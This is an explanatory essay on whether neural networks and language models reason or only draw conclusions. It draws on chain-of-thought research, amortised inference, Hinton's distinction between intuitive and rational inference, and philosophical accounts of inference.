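# Whether machine learning systems reason or only reach conclusions

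## How a trained network reaches an answer

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Machine learning systems now translate texts, recognise faces and solve competition mathematics problems. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a system reasons about its input or only reaches a conclusion, with nothing between input and answer that counts as reasoning. The dispute depends on how these systems compute.

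### Layers and the forward pass

Almost all the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large network has many billions of them.

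An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the network's parameters during training. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further examples, often billions of times, and the network develops useful features in the process. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

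A network's parameters normally stay fixed after training. When a user supplies an input, the first layer processes it, each later layer processes the previous layer's result, and the last layer produces the output. This is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard question gets as many stages of computation as an easy one. A researcher with the right tools can record the numbers that the middle layers compute, but the network cannot go back and correct an earlier layer's result during the pass.

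### Language models and written steps

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Writing a sentence of twenty tokens therefore takes twenty passes.

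*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this loop can matter. The researchers asked two OpenAI models of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4, whether each of 500 numbers was prime, that is, divisible only by 1 and itself. On this and two similar sets of questions, the first token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A single pass had fixed the answer, and the model then wrote its explanation with that answer already in the text. ChatGPT got 339 of the 500 wrong and GPT-4 got 374 wrong. In one case GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it does not.

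Zhang and colleagues then added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the questions, and the errors fell to 2 for ChatGPT and 37 for GPT-4. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a system that answered "yes" every time would have had a perfect score. The large fall in errors therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correct division.

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. Bengio and colleagues give an example, adapted from real responses, in which two models answer a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. The model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then forced each line of the riddle to fit. The model with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean. At one point in its chain of thought,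 it said the pencil and the candle fit well but gave a reason that counts against them.

At first, users had to ask for a chain of thought. Developers now train models to write one without being asked, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when its outcome earns a reward. A language model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka credits OpenAI's o1 with making the idea popular and says the first detailed public recipe came about four months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

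That recipe, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is simple in outline. For each question, an early version of the model wrote 16 responses. A program rewarded a response for a correct final answer and for keeping its working and its answer in the required format. It then compared each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training made responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. During training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier lines and attempts at other methods. DeepSeek gave the model no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage, and the reward did not depend on whether the individual steps were sound. The procedure selects for text that tends to end in right answers,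 which does not guarantee that the text is also a good argument.

Reasoning models are now the standard product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers cannot switch off the models' "thinking". They can choose among five levels of effort, but the model determines when to think and for how long. OpenAI offers a similar setting, which on some models includes "none". According to documentation from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may write no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at a high setting. The same network can thus answer directly or after pages of working. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that reasoning tokens are billed to the customer and use up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

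### Is 391 prime?

391 is 17 × 23, so it is not prime. Suppose three systems are asked whether 391 is prime and all of them output "no".

Three different systems can answer the question "Is 391 prime?" The first is a classifier, a network trained on numbers labelled "prime" or "not prime", which produces an answer in one forward pass. The second is an ordinary program of a few lines, which divides 391 by 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 17, which leaves no remainder. If 17 and 19 had also left remainders, it could have stopped there, because 20 × 20 is more than 391. The third is a language model, which writes that dividing 391 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, by 11 leaves 6, by 13 leaves 1, and by 17 gives exactly 23, and then writes "no".

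Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, trained a network to identify primes using the first million integers and tested it on the next two million. It correctly classified over 99% of the primes but only 79% of the other numbers. It did worst on products of exactly two primes, such as 391, misclassifying 71% of them as prime, compared with 1.5% of numbers with five prime factors.

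A crude shortcut would explain much of this. Lee and Kim presented each number to the network as a position in a grid, and one coordinate was the remainder on division by 150, which shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number. A rule that called every number prime unless 2, 3 or 5 divides it would misclassify about 21% of the non-primes in the test range, and the network misclassified 21% of them. The errors fit this rule less well when broken down by number of factors, so the shortcut remains a guess about what the network learned. If the guess is right, a classifier of this type would call 391 prime unless it had memorised that number.

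*Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes a classifier that judged whether a number was prime without dividing the number by anything. It used how often the number appeared on web pages together with words such as "prime", "composite" and "orange". The reported score was 18 out of 19, with 110 as the only mistake, but that count treats 91 as prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the correct score is 17.

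So a correct answer can come from a procedure that has little to do with the definition of a prime, and the word "no" reveals little about which procedure was used. Two recent papers give examples from language models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.23 on a task when it had to justify its answers, and 0.51 when it only had to answer yes or no. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, got roughly 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes in a row with the right product. The paper counts this as a failure because the model avoided the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But anyone can follow the model's steps, which suggests that a model can use the wrong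 method and still be reasoning.

The three systems differ in what happens between the question and the answer. By the time the program reaches 17, it has an intermediate result, "no divisor so far", on which the next step builds. If someone then asks for a factor of 391, the program already has one, and anyone can check it with a single multiplication. The classifier produces only a verdict and perhaps a degree of confidence. A developer who wanted a factor would have to train a network for that purpose.

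The language model is harder to classify. It writes out its divisions, later tokens can draw on them, and it can write that a line was mistaken and redo it. But any line may be wrong, and the final "no" may not depend on any of them. A model that met "391 = 17 × 23" in its training text could produce the answer from memory and write divisions that play no part in reaching it. A language model can also fail to finish. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a small model called Qwen3-8B had to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response tried small primes in turn and was still working on 43 when it reached its token limit, so it gave no answer.

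### Two sets of borrowed words

People are also tempted to call 91 prime, because it is odd and appears in none of the times tables most of them learned, and seeing that 7 divides it takes a moment's work. In psychology, dual-process theory divides human thought into two kinds, which correspond to the quick guess and the slower check. Keith Stanovich and Richard West named the fast, automatic, effortless kind System 1 and the slow, deliberate, sequential kind System 2, and Daniel Kahneman made the terms famous. AI researchers often loosely call an answer in a single pass System 1 and a chain of thought System 2. The labels are handy, but psychologists still argue over how well the theory describes people, and the analogy by itself is no evidence about networks.

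The word "inference" is more confusing, because three fields use it differently. In machine learning it means running a trained model on an input, rather than training it. In statistics it means generalising from a sample to the population behind it, which is closer to what happens during training. In philosophy and logic it means drawing a conclusion from premises. Every classifier performs inference in the engineers' sense, but that doesn't show whether it infers in the philosophers' sense. This ambiguity can affect definitions of reasoning. *The rise of reasoning machines* (Interconnects, 2025), a post which argues that language models do reason, defines reasoning as drawing conclusions "by generating inferences from observations". The prime classifier would easily meet this definition if "inferences" had the engineers' meaning, but if it had the philosophers' meaning, we would still have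 to decide whether the classifier makes any, which is the harder question.

### The claim and two questions

The claim examined here is that many machine learning systems draw conclusions without reasoning. Such a system, called a conclusion-drawer, goes from input to answer without producing intermediate conclusions that it can inspect, reuse or revise. Explicit sequential reasoning instead reaches an answer through a series of intermediate conclusions, each available to later steps. The prime classifier is a clear example of a conclusion-drawer, and the division program is a clear example of explicit sequential reasoning. Whether language models reason in this way is disputed.

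If the claim is right, it matters what the explicit steps add. A large enough network with enough training might reach all the same answers in one pass, and the steps would then only make the work easier to check. Or some problems may be impossible to solve in a single pass. It also matters whether a general-purpose system needs both abilities. The division program is always right about primes but can do nothing else, and even a careful reasoner needs a quick way to judge which step to try next.

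## Conclusions drawn in one learned mapping

The case for saying that these systems conclude without reasoning fits into a short argument:

1. The system computes its answer by a fixed mapping that it has learned from data.
2. The system forms no intermediate conclusions that it can inspect, reuse or revise.
3. Reasoning requires such conclusions.

Therefore the system reaches its conclusions without reasoning.

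Strictly, premises 2 and 3 are enough. A printed table of primes forms no intermediate conclusions, so if reasoning requires them, the table does not reason, wherever its entries came from. Premise 1 helps explain how a system that never works anything out could still usually be right, as good image classifiers are. If training has already fitted the mapping to many examples, the work behind a good answer took place before anyone asked the question.

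A system that computes a fixed mapping can still draw intermediate conclusions. The division program that found 17 × 23 = 391 always gives the same output for the same input, so it computes a fixed mapping in the mathematical sense, and it does so through a series of intermediate results. Whether a learned mapping does anything similar depends on its inner workings, and the answer may differ between types of system.

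### Which systems fit

Premise 3 is about reasoning in general, so it holds for every system or for none. The table applies the other two premises to seven kinds of system.

| System | Fixed learned mapping? | No intermediate conclusions? | Result if premise 3 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Yes, in one forward pass | Yes, as far as its output shows | Concludes without reasoning |
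| Recommender that scores films for a user | Yes | Yes, as far as its output shows | Concludes without reasoning |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes, though some make several rounds | Partly: some revise a draft structure | Unclear |
| Language model answering at once | Yes, for a one-token answer | Disputed | Concludes without reasoning, unless it has hidden steps |
| Language model writing steps | For each token, but not for the answer as a whole | No, if the answer depends on the steps | Argument does not apply |
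| Game player with search | Only for the network that rates moves and positions | No: it stores and updates its ratings as it looks ahead | Argument does not apply |
| Theorem prover with hand-written rules | No | No: it keeps each proved line for later use | Argument does not apply |

If a premise is false of a system, the argument doesn't establish whether that system reasons. A theorem prover, for example, keeps its intermediate conclusions, but showing that it reasons would take a further argument, since reasoning might require other things.

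Of these examples, protein structure prediction fits the category least well. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It passes its draft structure back through the same network several times, so later rounds can reuse and correct earlier results, although few people would call a set of coordinates a line of argument.

Two further disputes affect the language-model rows, one over whether a single pass contains hidden steps and the other over whether written steps produce the answer that follows them. Researchers have investigated both questions. Philosophers disagree about premise 3.

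### Hinton's intuitive and rational inference

Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, made a similar distinction in 1990 in *Mapping part-whole hierarchies into connectionist networks*. "Connectionist" was then the usual word for networks of simple, neuron-like units. The blog post *Inference and reasoning* quotes the paper's central passage at length.

In the networks Hinton had in mind, units influence one another back and forth, adjusting their activity until the whole network settles into a stable state, rather than passing input once through a stack of layers. To draw a conclusion, one holds some units fixed to represent the premises, lets the rest settle, and reads the conclusion off another group of units. The network's knowledge of the subject is stored in the strengths of its connections. Hinton used the term "intuitive inference" for reaching a conclusion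 in a single settling. More complex problems need several settlings in sequence, with the same parts of the network used for different intuitive inferences, and he called this "rational inference".

Hinton's criterion was whether the assignment of things in the problem to parts of the hardware changes during the inference, not whether the work is done in parallel or in sequence. A single settling can look like step-by-step inference because it usually takes many rounds of adjustment, and the easy conclusions may emerge before the hard ones.

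An earlier paper, Hinton's *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (1988), shows what such a change involves. It starts with a network that recognises four-letter words. The network has a separate unit for each letter in each position, so an H at the start of a word and an H in second place activate different units. This lets the network recognise all four letters at once, but it has to store its knowledge of what an H looks like four times. The alternative is a single letter recogniser that attends to one position at a time. The same units then deal with each letter in turn, and the network has to store each result before it moves to the next.

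Hinton also let the same object occupy different units at different times. His example was a room with a picture of another room on the wall. While the network attends to the real room, a few units hold a brief description of the pictured room. When attention moves to the picture, the main network represents the pictured room and can apply everything it has learned about rooms to it. To return to the real room, the network needs a working memory of its earlier state. Hinton found it "tempting" to treat each such change as one step in the network's train of thought.

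The 1990 paper also gives an example from ordinary computers. A machine can multiply two whole numbers with a single instruction, using a dedicated circuit, or it can run a program that multiplies in stages. For 23 × 17, the program might compute 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 10 = 230, then add them to get 391, while the circuit produces 391 at once. But a circuit built for 32-bit numbers (numbers of up to 32 binary digits) may fail on 33-bit ones, whereas the program can handle longer numbers by applying the same small operations to more parts of the number. The same inference can therefore be intuitive on one machine and rational on another. Hinton's labels describe how a system gets an answer, so the question and the answer don't show which label applies.

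By this criterion, adding layers is not enough to turn a classifier into a rational reasoner, because each layer still has a fixed function. A language model that writes out its steps is a better candidate. When it writes "391 = 17 × 23", a result from the upper layers becomes input to the lowest layer on the next pass, so the whole network can work on it again. This only loosely resembles Hinton's change of assignment, because he was describing networks that settle.

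Hinton called people "huge instruction set computers" because he thought they use a few steps in sequence, each involving an enormous amount of computation. People also appear able to add to their instruction set, because a sequence repeated often enough can turn into a single intuitive inference. The 1988 paper suggests one way this could happen. Each time the slow letter recogniser identifies a letter, the units for that position could adjust their connections to predict the result directly from the image. After enough practice, they would no longer need the recogniser. Engineers now use the term "distillation" for this kind of training, in which a network learns to give immediately the answers that a slower, step-by-step process produced.

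### Paying for answers in advance

The general name for this in statistics and machine learning is amortised inference. To amortise a cost is to spread it out, as a factory spreads the price of a machine over everything the machine makes. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), the term came from research on approximate statistical inference, while researchers in robot control and reinforcement learning developed the same methods under other names.

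Let *x* be a problem, *q* a candidate solution, and *L*(*x*, *q*) a loss, a number that measures how bad *q* is as a solution to *x*. Search solves each problem separately:

for each new *x*, find the *q* that minimises *L*(*x*, *q*)

Amortised inference looks for a single function *f* that does well on a large collection of problems *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

once, choose *f* to minimise *L*(*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) + … + *L*(*x*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ)); then, for each new *x*, output *f*(*x*)

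Search evaluates the loss while answering, so it can compare candidates and keep the better one, whereas the learned function uses the loss only during training. Amos calls such a model "fully amortized" and finds it remarkable how often it predicts good solutions without evaluating the loss after training. Because it answers without the loss, the model has no candidates to compare and no measure of how good its answer is, which is close to premise 2.

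Developers can also train *f* on solved examples by making *f*(*x*) as close as possible to a known best solution. Somebody or something must find those solutions first. People usually supply the labels for an image classifier, while in Hinton's proposal the slow letter recogniser would supply the solutions.

Whether training in advance saves computation depends on how many questions people will ask. Suppose that training takes 1,000,000 units of computation, a search takes 100 units per question, and a forward pass takes 1. After *N* questions, search has used 100*N* units and the learned mapping 1,000,000 + *N*, so the mapping uses less computation in total after about 10,100 questions. For 1,000 questions, search uses 100,000 units and the mapping 1,001,000. For a million questions, search uses 100,000,000 and the mapping 2,000,000, a fiftieth as much.

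The savings per answer can be far larger than in this example. Amos timed a network on 1,024 inference problems about images of handwritten digits. It solved them all in 0.4 milliseconds, while an ordinary optimisation method took 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality. Amos gives the speed-up as 25,000 times, although the rounded times imply 20,000. In another test, a network that chose the forces for 17 joint movements of a simulated humanoid was about 1,000 times faster than working out the best forces from scratch. These comparisons exclude training time, and Amos warns that training such a model often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

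The same choice exists for language models. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes two ways to get better answers from a model using a verifier, a program that scores answers. One can have the model write many answers to each question and use the verifier to pick among them, or train the model further so that a single answer is likely to score well. Both methods aim at the same distribution of answers, and they differ mainly in whether the extra computation happens during training or each time a user asks a question.

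### Why new kinds of problem are the weak point

A learned mapping usually falls somewhat short of the best solution that search could have found. The shortfall on a given problem is called the amortisation gap:

amortisation gap at *x* = *L*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) − (the smallest *L*(*x*, *q*) over all allowed *q*)

The gap between a learned mapping's output and the right answer can grow outside the training range. Suppose a very simple model is trained to find the positive square root of *x*, with the loss (*q*² − *x*)², which is zero when its answer *q* is exactly right. From values of *x* between 1 and 4, it learns the straight line *f*(*x*) = (*x* + 2)/3. For *x* = 2.25 it gives about 1.42, and the true root is 1.5. For *x* = 100 it gives 34, and the true root is 10. The sum that training minimised had no term for 100, so training did not correct the error there. A larger network could fit the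 range from 1 to 4 almost perfectly and still be badly wrong at 100 for the same reason.

Search doesn't have this problem, because it works on the new *x* itself. An old method for finding square roots divides *x* by a guess, averages the result with the guess, and repeats. When *x* is 100, starting from the bad guess of 34 gives 18.5, 11.9, 10.2, and then 10.0. Each number is an intermediate conclusion that the next step improves on, and anyone can check it by squaring it.

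Even on the kind of data a network was trained for, the gap can be considerable. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), by Cremer and colleagues, measured it in networks that infer, from an image, a few hidden quantities that could have generated it. The answer in this case is a probability distribution, and it has to come from a limited family of simple ones. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) sets out the resulting sum:

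total error = approximation gap + amortisation gap

The approximation gap is the error that remains even with the best distribution in the family. Cremer and colleagues found that this gap and the amortisation gap were about equal on handwritten digits. The amortisation gap was larger on pictures of clothing and much larger on small colour photographs. A bigger network narrowed the amortisation gap. The gap arises partly because one set of parameters has to serve every input, as *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) explains, and a bigger network can make finer distinctions between inputs. But more capacity does not give the network a way to handle problems unlike any it was trained on.

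Amos thinks a learned mapping works best on a well-defined class of problems whose solutions change smoothly as the problem changes. The opposite extreme would be a network trained to solve "every optimization problem in the universe". Dai and Du point out that a robot controller trained to act in one pass has learned to do so for one goal and would need new training for another. A planner that searches before each action can take on a new goal or avoid a new obstacle as soon as someone adds a term to the loss.

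Many systems combine the two by using the learned answer as the starting point for a search. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) reports a test with fractals, intricate images that a computer can generate by repeatedly applying a few simple transformations. The task was to recover the transformations from the image. Searches that began from the network's prediction did better than searches that began at random, even when the random searches had twice the computing budget. The method was also tested on an outside set of images that broke several of the assumptions behind the training data. There, starting from the prediction matched the average accuracy of a leading search method and failed less often, though the leading method found a closer fit for most individual images. A learned mapping can therefore be useful on unfamiliar problems even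 when its own answer isn't good enough, provided that something else checks and improves it.

### Could a single pass contain a search?

Beren Millidge applied this distinction to AI systems in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture before reasoning models existed. By "direct optimisation" he meant search. He counted essentially all supervised learning (training on labelled examples) as amortised, because the trained network goes from data to answer in one pass. He thought future general-purpose AI would probably be mostly amortised with some search, because people appear to work that way. In a footnote he described chain-of-thought prompting as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

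Millidge supports the distinction by comparing what each kind of system would do with unlimited computing power. A search would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortised system would become a perfect model of the solutions in its training data, which may not include the best one. His example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. The most likely continuation, given its training data, is what people today imagine such a textbook would contain.

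This holds for a fixed collection of training text, but developers can enlarge it. One commenter on the post noted that extra computing power in reinforcement learning would mostly go into giving the system more experience. If that experience includes better solutions, the system can learn them. DeepSeek's R1, for example, learned from its own successful attempts at problems.

Another commenter raised an objection that applies to the three-premise argument. A feed-forward network (one that passes its input through the layers once) can compute a very large range of functions, and nobody has shown that this range contains no searches. Language models are good at imitating people who plan and pursue goals, which the commenter took as a sign that something close to search happens inside the forward pass. If so, premise 1 could be true of a network and premise 2 false, because the network would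 compute a fixed learned mapping that works by generating candidates and comparing them.

A third commenter replied that training on this scale might instead produce a great many rules of thumb that together look like planning. Imitation of planners is therefore weak evidence of internal search, since a large enough set of rules could produce the same behaviour. In a postscript, Millidge allowed that internal search was possible, citing findings that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems (fitting a straight-line relationship to data), perhaps by running an iterative method internally. He still thought a powerful search unlikely within one pass, because the pass has a fixed length and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does. These constraints limit the length of a search but do not rule out a short one. They also apply only within a single pass, and a model that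 writes out steps makes many passes.

### What people do without effort

Before large language models, Sarah Constantin's *Distinctions in Types of Thought* (2017), a self-described speculative essay, expressed the same suspicion about neural networks in more psychological terms. It distinguished effortful from effortless thinking. A fluent speaker notices a grammatical mistake automatically, while a beginner has to look for it. This distinction is separate from concentration, since a pianist can be wholly absorbed in a familiar piece and still play it without effort.

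Constantin guessed that deep neural networks were "generally doing effortless flow", because they excelled at recognising patterns and learning movements, which people also do without much effort. That evidence is weaker now that networks can solve competition mathematics problems, which most people find very hard work. But reasoning models write long chains of thought to solve them, so her guess could still be right about a single forward pass.

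Her doubt about reasoning also depended on a claim about awareness. In people, she argued, effortful attention requires awareness, and systematic thought usually requires effortful attention. She took the machine learning systems of the time to have no awareness, so she saw reason to doubt that they would be much good at reasoning. But she did not know whether these requirements hold in principle or only happen to hold in people, and without an answer, her argument gives no strong reason to doubt that machines can reason.

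Constantin also denied that classic planning algorithms reason, even though they work through explicit steps, because programmers wrote the procedures into them. She thought people generate their procedures from simpler perceptions. By her standard, the division program does not reason about 391 either.

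## What philosophers and computer scientists count as reasoning

Premise 3, that reasoning requires intermediate conclusions, is close to a definition John Locke gave in the seventeenth century. Locke thought the mind can sometimes compare two ideas directly and see whether they agree. When it can't, it has to search for other ideas that connect them, and he called this search reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) quotes Locke to support its own definition of reasoning as search, a procedure whose course depends on how hard the problem is. An image classifier does the same amount of work on every image, so by this definition it doesn't reason.

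*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who wonders whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. She can answer even if she has never studied the question, by chaining together facts she learned separately, such as when Aristotle lived and when coffee machines were invented.

Most philosophers who write about reasoning start with something smaller, a single move from premises to a conclusion. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, give the example of someone looking for her keys, which are either in her bag or in her jacket. They aren't in her jacket, so she concludes that they are in her bag. There are no steps between the premises and the conclusion. If this is reasoning, premise 3 is false as it stands, and reaching an answer in one step doesn't show that a system isn't reasoning. The system might still lack something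 else that reasoning requires.

Philosophers have to explain what makes a move from one thought to another an inference, since one thought can also cause another without any inference. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), many philosophers use "inference" and "reasoning" interchangeably, though some reserve "reasoning" for a more demanding activity.

### The taking condition

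Paul Boghossian's *What Is Inference?* (2014) gives the most demanding of the well-known accounts. Under what Boghossian called the taking condition, a thinker makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The woman looking for her keys meets this condition if she concludes that they are in her bag because she takes the other two facts to support this.

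One of Boghossian's reasons for the condition was the case of a habitual depressive. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", the thought causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't inferring anything, and Boghossian's explanation was that the man doesn't take his own fun to be evidence of suffering. Boghossian also found it hard to see how, without the condition, reasoning could be something people do and not just something that happens to them. He also used the condition to explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Without a proof, or someone's word that there is one, nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem.

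McHugh and Way think the condition is too demanding. They understand taking one thing to support another as representing that support in some way. Acting as if the support existed is not enough, since someone who walks across a floor acts as if it is strong without having to think about its strength. If the representation is a belief, every reasoner needs the concept of a reason or something like it, which young children and animals seem to lack. The belief also needs justification. A detective who takes fingerprints on a weapon to support the butler's guilt presumably relies on a general principle about fingerprints, and applying that principle seems to be another inference. It is also unclear what role the belief plays in reasoning. If it is an extra premise, the condition applies again to the longer list of premises, which leads to the infinite regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895.

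Boghossian later proposed that taking the premises to support the conclusion is an intuition, a conscious impression that the conclusion follows. McHugh and Way had already considered this version. An intuition may need no justification, which removes one difficulty. But a child would still need the concept of support in order to reason, and the intuition's role in reasoning would be as unclear as the belief's.

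McHugh and Way also look for other explanations of Boghossian's cases. Every theory of inference has to say which causal connections between beliefs are the right kind, and a theory that managed this would already exclude the depressive. Whatever explains why nobody can directly take the axioms to support Fermat's Last Theorem could probably also explain why nobody can directly infer the theorem from them. They do keep a weaker claim, that anyone who makes an inference is committed to the view that the premises support the conclusion, even if she never thinks about it. Their reason is that it would be irrational to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of such things.

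In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that young children and animals make inferences. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog in the same position may fetch a ball to play with. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know without inferring it. Adults also infer without reflecting. You might know that a friend cancels bike rides when it rains, hear a forecast of rain, go to bed wondering what the friend will do, and wake up knowing that the ride is off. Boghossian replied to such examples that the new belief may be a sudden intuition, which earlier beliefs cause but do not justify. Smithies answers that the new belief is knowledge only if the earlier ones are, so they do more than cause it.

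Smithies also uses the depressive's case to argue against the condition. Suppose the man does believe that his having fun supports the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that this belief, together with the thought that he is having fun, produces the conclusion by mere association. He now takes his premise to support his conclusion, and believes the conclusion because of that, but he still hasn't made an inference. The condition therefore fails to separate inference from association, though doing so was a main reason for adopting it.

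These objections are strong against the claim that all inference involves taking, but they are less help in deciding whether machines reason. McHugh, Way and Smithies all write about transitions between a person's own beliefs, and Smithies doubts that anyone can define inference in simpler terms. Their papers contain no test that one could apply to a neural network.

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, tries to keep a modest form of taking that animals could manage. In one type of experiment, people and animals judge whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse, with a reward for a right answer and a time-out for a wrong one. They can also decline to answer, and mostly do so when the pattern is borderline. Melis attributes this to a feeling of uncertainty and suggests that a feeling of rightness could similarly guide an inference. Because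 a feeling is not a belief, it wouldn't need support from a further belief. But in a study that Melis cites, such feelings followed the plausibility of a conclusion more closely than the validity of the argument for it.

### Inference without reasoning

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber distinguish inference from reasoning. They use "inference" for any process that extracts new information from existing information. They think most inference is intuitive, because specialised mechanisms in the mind produce conclusions without our being aware of how. They use "reasoning" much more narrowly, for producing reasons to justify oneself or persuade others, and for judging the reasons other people give. On this view, the toddler infers that her father is home but doesn't reason about it.

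Mercier and Sperber wanted to explain why people are often lazy and biased when they come up with arguments but much sharper when they assess someone else's. In a 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, participants gave arguments for their answers to logic problems. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it were another person's. Participants who didn't notice rejected the argument more than half of the time. This makes sense if reasoning evolved for debate, where other people will catch one's mistakes. The account's main difficulty is solitary reasoning. A mathematician may work alone on a proof for years, and it is hard to describe all of that as preparation for convincing colleagues.

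### Following a rule

John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) describes reasoning as a "rule-governed operation" on the contents of a person's beliefs and intentions. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, quotes one of his rules, which logicians call modus ponens: "From p and (if p then q), to derive q." McHugh and Way report that, on Broome's view, a reasoner is disposed to believe the conclusion when she believes the premises, and doing so seems right to her. Broome thought this amounts to taking the premises to support the conclusion, but his account requires less of her than Boghossian's, because she needs no separate thought about support.

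Valaris, who accepts the taking condition, objects that such rules are about the reasoner's beliefs rather than the subject she is reasoning about. Someone who works out that Socrates is mortal because he is human is thinking about Socrates. To get from the rule to Socrates, she would have to apply it to this case, which would be another piece of reasoning. Broome worded his rule to avoid mentioning belief, but Valaris replies that "derive" can only mean "come to believe by reasoning". McHugh and Way suggest that a person can follow a rule just by having the right dispositions, without thinking about the rule. Valaris thinks this leaves the dispositions unexplained.

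Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set aside the question of how things seem to the reasoner and treat inference as a type of process that psychologists can identify by experiment. They call the basic type a bare inferential transition, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. Both thoughts have separate parts, as sentences do.
2. The mind has a rule in its basic workings by which thoughts of the one form normally lead to thoughts of the other.
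3. Nothing else, such as a blow to the head, is responsible for the transition.

For example, the thought that Bertha is a brown cow might lead to the thought that Bertha is a cow. A mind with the right rule would also go from "brown dog" to "dog", because the rule depends on the thought's structure, not its subject. The mind only has to work this way when nothing interferes. It doesn't need to store a statement of the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. If the person is also disposed to think "this, therefore that", Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call it a rich inferential transition, which is their version of explicit taking.

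Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast inference with association. Suppose someone learns that bananas are red and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank. She will stop concluding that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association doesn't respond to evidence like this, and weakens only when one of the two things repeatedly occurs without the other. They also cite evidence that people can make inferences quickly and without awareness. Reverberi and colleagues showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, though a plain association should work in both directions.

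The definition excludes the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" unless the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Without that thought, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum classify the step as an association, even though the conclusion must be true if the premise is. The definition also excludes inferences that use mental images, since an image doesn't divide into parts as a sentence does.

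### General procedures and animal minds

Nicholas Shea drew a broader distinction in 2023, between content-specific and non-content-specific computations, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models. A content-specific computation depends on the particular things it is about. A network that has learned to label certain pixel patterns "dog" performs one, as does a language model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A non-content-specific computation uses the same procedure whatever the content, as modus ponens does. Millière and Buckner connect such general procedures with the flexibility that people often associate with reasoning.

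A prime classifier that had memorised the label of 391 would be doing a content-specific computation, while one that checked whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number would be applying a general procedure. The second classifier would wrongly label 391 as prime, so a general procedure can still be a bad one. Defining reasoning by generality alone would also count a pocket calculator as reasoning, because it adds every pair of numbers in the same way. The definition would fit people badly too, because they often rely on content. For example, they are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable.

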